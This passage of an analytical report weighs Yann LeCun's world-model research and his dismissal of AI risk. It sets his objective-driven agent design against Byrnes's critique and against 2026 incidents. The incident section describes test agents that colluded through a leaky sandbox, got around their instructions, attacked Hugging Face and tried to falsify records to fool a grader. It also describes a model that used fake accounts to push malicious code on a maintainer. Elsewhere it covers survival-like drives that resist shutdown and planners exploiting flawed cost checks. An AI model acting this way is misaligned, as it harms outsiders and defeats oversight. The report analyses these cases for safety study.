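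His main argument for learning from the physical world is a comparison of quantities. According to the 雷峰网 transcript, he estimated that all the public text on the internet comes to about 30 trillion tokens. At two to three bytes each, that is roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, and a person would need about 400,000 years to read it. For a child, he counted 2 million optic nerve fibers, each carrying about one byte per second. The transcript puts a four-year-old's waking life at 60,000 hours, which can't be right, since four years contain only about 35,000 hours. With 12 waking hours a day, the sum is

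$$2{,}000{,}000 \times 1 \times 17{,}500 \times 3{,}600 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

So his conclusion survives the correction: a four-year-old has received about as much data through the eyes as the internet holds in public text.

However, the number of bytes in a source is a poor measure of how much can be learned from it. What a person sees usually changes very little from one moment to the next, while text is a condensed record of what people found worth writing down. LeCun's own argument for JEPAs is that much of what a camera records is unpredictable detail that a good encoder should discard. Children born blind also grow up to be intelligent, although they miss nearly all of the data in his calculation and rely on touch, hearing and language.

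V-JEPA 2 also poses a problem for LeCun's case. Its training clips came from more than a million hours of video, over 50 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, but it is nowhere near as capable as a four-year-old. Large amounts of visual data are evidently not enough to match a child's abilities. A child also acts on the world and learns from the results, and LeCun stresses that children and animals learn far more efficiently than machines. This makes how a system learns more important than how much data it receives.

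### Why video is harder than text

The remaining argument concerns that method. A language model can handle uncertainty about the next word by giving every word in its vocabulary a probability, because the vocabulary is finite. As LeCun explained to Manyika, nobody knows how to do the same for every possible frame of a video. Much of what determines the next frame is also missing from the input. In the keynote he gave the example of a camera pointing at the corner of a room, where the next frame may depend on whether someone outside the picture walks in.

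Some researchers have tried to get around this by cutting video into small squares and treating them like words. "Frankly, it doesn't work that well," LeCun told Manyika. AMI Labs (2026), the company he now chairs, likewise says that generative training has been astonishingly successful for language but is poorly suited to data from cameras and other sensors.

The JEPA models provide evidence against predicting pixels, above all V-JEPA 2-AC's speed advantage over Nvidia's video generator. But the claim that predicting pixels fails on video is too strong, because Apple's SALT succeeds while using pixel prediction in its training. These comparisons also do not count against language models as such, since a language model can get its knowledge of video from a separate encoder.

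Researchers have already combined JEPAs with language models. A JEPA can't answer a question in words, so Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model and trained the combination on captions and questions about images and videos. With 8 billion weights in the language model, it set a record for models of its size by scoring 84.0 on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about video.

Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *V-JEPA-LM*, found that this kind of training can leave much of the encoder's information unused. They tested a similar combination on 540 questions about changes in the speed of a video, each with three possible answers. A linear probe on the frozen V-JEPA features got 86.7% right. The language model got 33.7%, no better than guessing, and in 89% of cases it gave the same answer after the researchers changed the clip's speed. A probe at the point where the encoder's output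 entered the language model still scored 83.5%, so the information had not been lost before then. But ordinary captions and questions rarely depend on speed, so the language model had not learned to use it.

Kim and colleagues fixed this by changing the training data. They altered public videos so that the right answer changed with the clip. For example, a video of someone opening a rice cooker shows someone closing it when played backward. These questions made up only about 6% of the training examples, yet accuracy on the speed test rose to 92.8%. A language model connected to the caption-trained encoder SigLIP scored 34.8% at the same stage of the same training. By the end of training, the scores were 98.7% with V-JEPA and 55.7% with SigLIP.

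Part of that gap arises because SigLIP processes each frame separately. But Kim and colleagues also examined ViCLIP, which learns from text and can relate one frame to another. When they reversed or mirrored a video, V-JEPA's representations changed in a consistent way, while ViCLIP's did not. The representations of VideoMAE, which predicts pixels, changed consistently with mirroring and speed but not with reversal. This is good evidence that training on prediction teaches an encoder things about motion that training on captions leaves out, and it gives some further support to predicting representations instead of pixels.

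The same experiment counts against treating language models as a dead end. Its autoregressive language models, from the Qwen3 and Llama families, learned to use the encoder's knowledge of motion without any change to how they generate text. The version with 4 billion weights averaged 72.1 across eleven video benchmarks, while the best open model with 8 billion weights scored 64.8. The dialogue system that LeCun sketched in 2023 also allows for such a combination, since a planner chooses the representation of an answer and an autoregressive language model turns it into words.

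### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to pursue his program at his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), in Paris. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that it aims to build systems that "understand the physical world, have persistent memory, can reason, and can plan". He is executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun, who previously ran the health technology company Nabla, is chief executive. Nabla will be the first to use AMI's models. According to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026), AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment.

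Tech Brew (2025) also quotes LeCun as predicting that world models will be the dominant AI architecture within three to five years, and that "nobody in their right mind" will still use language models of today's type. That puts the deadline between late 2028 and late 2030. Language models will change in the meantime, so the second prediction could come true even if people still use newer types. LeBrun is more cautious. He said in July 2026 that world models complement language models and do not replace them, according to FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*.

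AMI has published little that would settle the matter. In June, *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (Tech Times, 2026) described a team of about a dozen people with no product. Researchers in LeCun's wider circle had just released two papers, one giving a formal proof about JEPAs and the other a benchmark on which current world models did poorly. By August, FutureSearch had found theoretical papers but no model weights or demonstrations, and AMI's updates page still had only its launch announcement. LeCun told the BBC in July that AMI would spend the rest of the year refining its model and hoped to see industrial uses in 2027.

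FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated a 15% chance that a world model will beat the leading language models on a recognized benchmark before 2028. Its forecaster admits to believing in language models, which is a reason to treat the estimate with some caution. Still, the estimate accounts for AMI first having to release a system and then choosing to compare it with language models.

LeCun told Manyika that "if an advance is not published, it's not research", because researchers who keep their work private can fool themselves. At Meta, his laboratory regularly released model weights along with its papers, so researchers at Apple and Hanyang University could run their own tests on V-JEPA. Outsiders can check AMI's mathematics, but they can't test its model until the company releases it or gives them access.

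## What does LeCun say about AI risk, and does his design support it?

LeCun does not expect AI to escape human control, and he thinks the agent he proposed in 2022 would be controllable by design. The design includes a place for safety rules, but nobody yet knows how to write rules that would hold in situations the designers didn't foresee. The investigations into the rogue-agent incidents of 2026 support his complaint about careless testing but not his claim that the agents did what people had asked.

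### Intelligence and the drive to dominate

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in primate evolution. One of their counterexamples is female Asian elephants, which are highly intelligent but live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. They describe intelligence as a means of reaching goals, not a source of them. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favored it, but AI systems never went through that process, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

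LeCun and Zador acknowledge other dangers, including AI weapons, failures in life-critical systems, lost jobs and greater inequality, and consider all of them more worrying than an accidental takeover. They write that even in the worst case, robots "will remain under our command".

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, are much more worried than he is. Their concern is that even without a survival instinct, a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off, since both make success more likely. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. The 2019 article does not answer this argument, because it addresses only the fear of a machine that wants power for its own sake.

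LeCun's tone has since hardened. In an interview for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), published by Fortune on October 1, he said he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline's "zero concerns" referred to incidents that year in which AI agents attacked outside systems during tests. He called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed poor oversight and system design. He sees safety as an engineering matter and thinks many AI labs do that engineering badly.

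He also called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded", and said that many people in AI safety have an agenda, by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement that takes the risk of AI catastrophe very seriously. These remarks are about the people giving the warnings and aren't evidence that the warnings are false. Talk of extinction may frighten the public and hurt the industry, as he says, but that wouldn't make the warnings false either.

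### The agent LeCun proposed

LeCun calls his approach objective-driven AI. The system chooses its actions by searching for those whose predicted outcome has the lowest cost. His 2022 paper divides the agent into six modules, including a cost module made up of the intrinsic cost and the trainable critic. The examples in the last column, of a robot clearing a table, are this report's own.

| Module | What it does | Example |
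|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the state of the world from the sensors | Locates the plates and a child standing nearby |
| World model | Fills in missing information and predicts the results of proposed actions | Predicts that a plate will fall if the arm moves left |
| Actor | Proposes actions, improves them and carries them out | Tries out different paths for the arm |
| Cost: intrinsic cost | Scores each state by fixed rules | Gives a high cost when the arm meets strong resistance |
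| Cost: trainable critic | Learns to predict future intrinsic cost | Learns that a leaning stack of plates usually falls |
| Short-term memory | Stores states and their costs | Supplies the past cases from which the critic learns |
| Configurator | Prepares the other modules for the task | Directs perception to the plates and sets the weight of each cost |

LeCun defines the total cost of a state s as

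$$C(s) = \sum_{i} u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_{j} v_j\, TC_j(s)$$

The IC terms are the fixed parts of the intrinsic cost, and the TC terms are the critic's learned predictions. The weights u and v determine how much each term counts. The agent plans in the same kind of loop as V-JEPA 2-AC, but it minimizes the sum of C over all the predicted states.

The intrinsic cost determines what kind of agent this is. LeCun suggests that it could be high near a fire or when the robot holds a dangerous tool, and low when people nearby are happy. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also lists violations of "hard-coded behavioral constraints", which serve as guardrails. LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside interference may change the intrinsic cost, because otherwise the agent could drift toward bad behavior.

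LeCun is confident because an objective-driven agent would reject a plan that breaks a guardrail, since its cost function would give that plan a high value. A language model, by contrast, can fail to follow an instruction because the instruction is only more text for it to process. LeCun also considers an objective easier to engineer than a full set of programmed behaviors, and more robust, because the agent can find new ways to meet it when conditions change.

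The formula is less strict than that argument requires. The intrinsic terms are fixed, but the configurator sets their weights so that the agent can focus on different subgoals at different times. A guardrail with a weight near zero has almost no effect. Designers could also fix the weights of the safety terms, but LeCun's formula leaves them adjustable.

The agent also does not always plan. Planning occupies its only world model, so LeCun adds a reactive mode, which he compares to fast, automatic human thinking. In this mode, a trained network produces an action directly from the perceived state, without using the world model or the cost. The network learns by imitating the results of earlier planning, so its actions would probably stay within the guardrails in familiar situations. In an unfamiliar situation, an action could violate them, and nothing would check it before the agent carried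 it out.

### Can anyone write the intrinsic cost?

A more basic objection concerns what the fixed terms should contain. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2023) accepts that LeCun's design might lead to controllable and kind AI, but says this would require an intrinsic cost that produces kindness or obedience. Byrnes, who works on this problem full time, says nobody knows how to write one.

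He starts with the drives that LeCun does specify, among them pain, hunger and curiosity. An agent that feels "hunger" when its battery is low has a reason to resist anyone who cuts off its power. In 2019, LeCun and Zador argued that AI would lack a survival instinct because it did not evolve. Three years later, LeCun proposed that engineers build something very like one into the machine. There is a good practical case for this, since a robot that ignores an overheating motor won't last long, but it means the 2019 argument gives no reassurance about such an agent.

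Byrnes argues that leaving out these drives would not be enough. The agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and even a harmless aim such as designing a better solar cell gives it reasons to seek resources and stay switched on. Humans have selfish drives too, but most also have an innate concern for others, which an engineer would have to build into the agent.

LeCun's paper has only a few phrases on how to do this, such as making human company and praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant, so Byrnes had to guess at an implementation. In his version, people watch videos of the robot and score each frame for signs such as human happiness and praise. Engineers train a network to predict the scores, then freeze the network and make it part of the intrinsic cost.

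He expects this to fail in two ways. The first is that the frozen network has to score situations unlike any in its training videos. An agent could get an excellent score by keeping people drugged and grateful. It might also discover that certain odd textures in a video make the network output a high happiness score, and start making such videos.

The critic can also fail, since it has to estimate the future cost of plans that nobody has tried. An agent capable of inventing new technology can choose among an enormous number of plans, and the critic will be badly wrong about some of them. Because the agent searches for the plan with the lowest predicted cost, it will tend to find plans whose cost the critic underestimates. LeCun counts the agent's flexibility as an advantage, but it also leads the agent to these mistakes.

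Byrnes thinks the problem may be solvable, because most people care about others and some mechanism in the brain must produce that concern. He guesses that the brain's equivalent of an intrinsic cost would fill hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of simplified code, but nobody knows what those lines are.

He also sees an advantage in designs like LeCun's. Keeping the world model and the critic in separate, known places gives researchers more options for inspecting and changing them. If they could read a trained critic well enough, they might be able to check directly what the agent was aiming for.

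One reply to Byrnes builds on this separation. It proposes an extra module, an "altruism controller", that tracks how much of each plan's low cost comes from concern for people and how much from aims such as saving power or gaining resources. Selfish aims would normally dominate small decisions, such as how to move an arm efficiently, while concern for people should dominate the plan for a whole day. If the module found an unusual balance or did not recognize the situation, it would make the agent reconsider at a higher level. The reply also suggests training parts of the critic to judge whether a plan meets human standards of ethics and scientific reasoning.

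The controller could be a useful alarm, and separate cost terms make it easier to build. It would not solve Byrnes's problem, because it can only compare the terms it receives. If the "concern for people" term gives a high score to drugged and grateful patients, the controller will detect no imbalance. According to the reply itself, the controller could fail, an agent able to tamper with itself could alter even the "immutable" cost, and the whole approach would need much new science. Byrnes answered that he had no idea what code would implement the proposed critics, even if they had to satisfy only one person's standards.

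### A guardrail for a robot arm

V-JEPA 2-AC's cost function measures only the distance to the goal image and has no safety term. Suppose a robot arm has to move a cup, and someone's hand is in the way. Two paths that leave the scene looking the same at the end have the same cost, even if one of them hits the hand.

An engineer could add a guardrail. The formula below is an illustration and not part of the actual system:

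$$E_{\text{safe}} = \lVert P(a_1,\ldots,a_T;\, s, z) - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert_1 + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} H(\hat{z}_t)$$

The first part is the original cost. In the second, ẑ_t is the predicted representation after t actions, H is a detector that returns a high number when someone is getting hurt, and λ sets how much H's output counts.

H is the hard part, because no single number in a representation stands for "hand" or "injury". Engineers would have to train H on labeled examples, much as they train a probe. They could freeze it afterward, as LeCun requires, but the examples would still limit its accuracy. If the encoder kept learning, the meaning of its numbers would gradually change, and the frozen H would make errors.

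H also depends on the prediction it receives. If the predictor misses that a person will reach for the cup, H evaluates a harmless scene. This is a particular problem for a JEPA because the method encourages the encoder to leave out whatever is hard to predict, such as people's sudden movements.

Searching through many plans makes the detector's errors more dangerous. In its timed trials, V-JEPA 2-AC considered 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, or 8,000 for every action. Suppose that 1,000 of them would hurt someone and that H misses one harmful plan in a thousand. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one harmful plan gets through is

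$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

If that plan is also the most direct route to the goal, it will have the lowest cost. The planner averages its best candidates, so a single stray plan would have little influence. But a detector that misses one plan will probably miss similar ones, and the search can then converge on those plans.

λ is also hard to choose. If it is too low, the arm will cause a small injury when doing so gets it closer to the goal. If it is very high, every false alarm will stop the arm.

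Some guardrails don't need such a detector. A robot can measure its speed, its position and the force on its joints, and engineers can set limits on all three. LeCun's paper mentions force overloads as one possible cost term. Limits like these may be enough in a fenced-off workspace, where his engineering view of safety is reasonable. But no sensor measures whether an agent's software or advice will harm someone.

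### The incidents of 2026

"Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," LeCun told Forlini. He blamed the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to isolate a test from the outside world, which he called "leaky and horribly designed". The agents were language models, so the incidents test his explanation of what went wrong, not his own design.

The larger incident took place at OpenAI in July. The company was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into test software. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organization METR sent two of its staff and a contractor to OpenAI for six days to find out why. They had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and published their findings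 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Much of the report supports LeCun. The agents communicated through a shared software store that wasn't designed to keep its users apart. OpenAI had investigated a security problem with the same store days earlier, then restarted its experiments. For the test, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking by one of the two models. METR thinks these filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. The benchmark's creators also estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat.

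But the agents were not following their instructions. They had been told to use one specific weakness in the test software and that any other method would fail. They discussed this rule at length and worked hard to get around it. They also recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, yet over 90% of those already active on the message board when the attack began soon joined in.

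LeCun's claim is more defensible if "asked" refers to the agents' goal, a passing score, rather than their instructions. Requests from other agents may also have played a part, since a researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to cooperate in certain cases. But interpreting "asked" as the agents' goal does little to support his optimism, because people who worry about AI risk have been warning about agents that break the rules they were given to pursue a score.

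METR found no sign that the agents wanted to dominate anyone, which supports half of LeCun and Zador's 2019 argument. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, and they broke into another company's systems because they thought the information might be there. But they still sought access to other people's computers because it was useful for their goal, which fits the argument from instrumental convergence.

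The incident also parallels Byrnes's objection. The agents believed, wrongly, that an automated grader would read the records of their work to check for cheating. At least 20% of them showed an interest in falsifying those records, and about 7% managed it in small tests. A guardrail in LeCun's design is likewise an automated check that an agent has to get past to reach a low cost. These findings are somewhat uncertain because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The investigators also did not examine how training had produced the behavior.

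The other incident happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had given several models a hacking challenge on a simulated network. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

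The test setup was partly to blame here too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and that the model ran without its normal hacking safeguards. AISI acknowledged that its choices had partly made the behavior possible.

It also looked beyond that explanation. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reported on simulated reruns of the test. Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The team found similar problems in other companies' models, though they were most pronounced in Mythos 5.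 A leaky sandbox explains how an agent could reach real people, but not why it attacked them when it could tell that this would do harm.

LeCun could fairly reply that this is a weakness of language models. Mythos 5 could give the right answer about harm, but nothing forced it to apply that answer when it acted. In his design, the planner would apply the harm term to every plan it considered. That would be an improvement, at least when the agent plans and doesn't just react. It would not help with the other finding, because if the perception module wrongly classified real people as simulated, the harm term would be low and the attack would go ahead.

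AISI agrees with LeCun about sandboxes. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) says that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. Better isolation would probably have kept both incidents from reaching outsiders, but it can't protect outsiders from agents in everyday use. AISI points out that people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision, and an agent that manages someone's email or maintains a company's software needs access to the real account or code.
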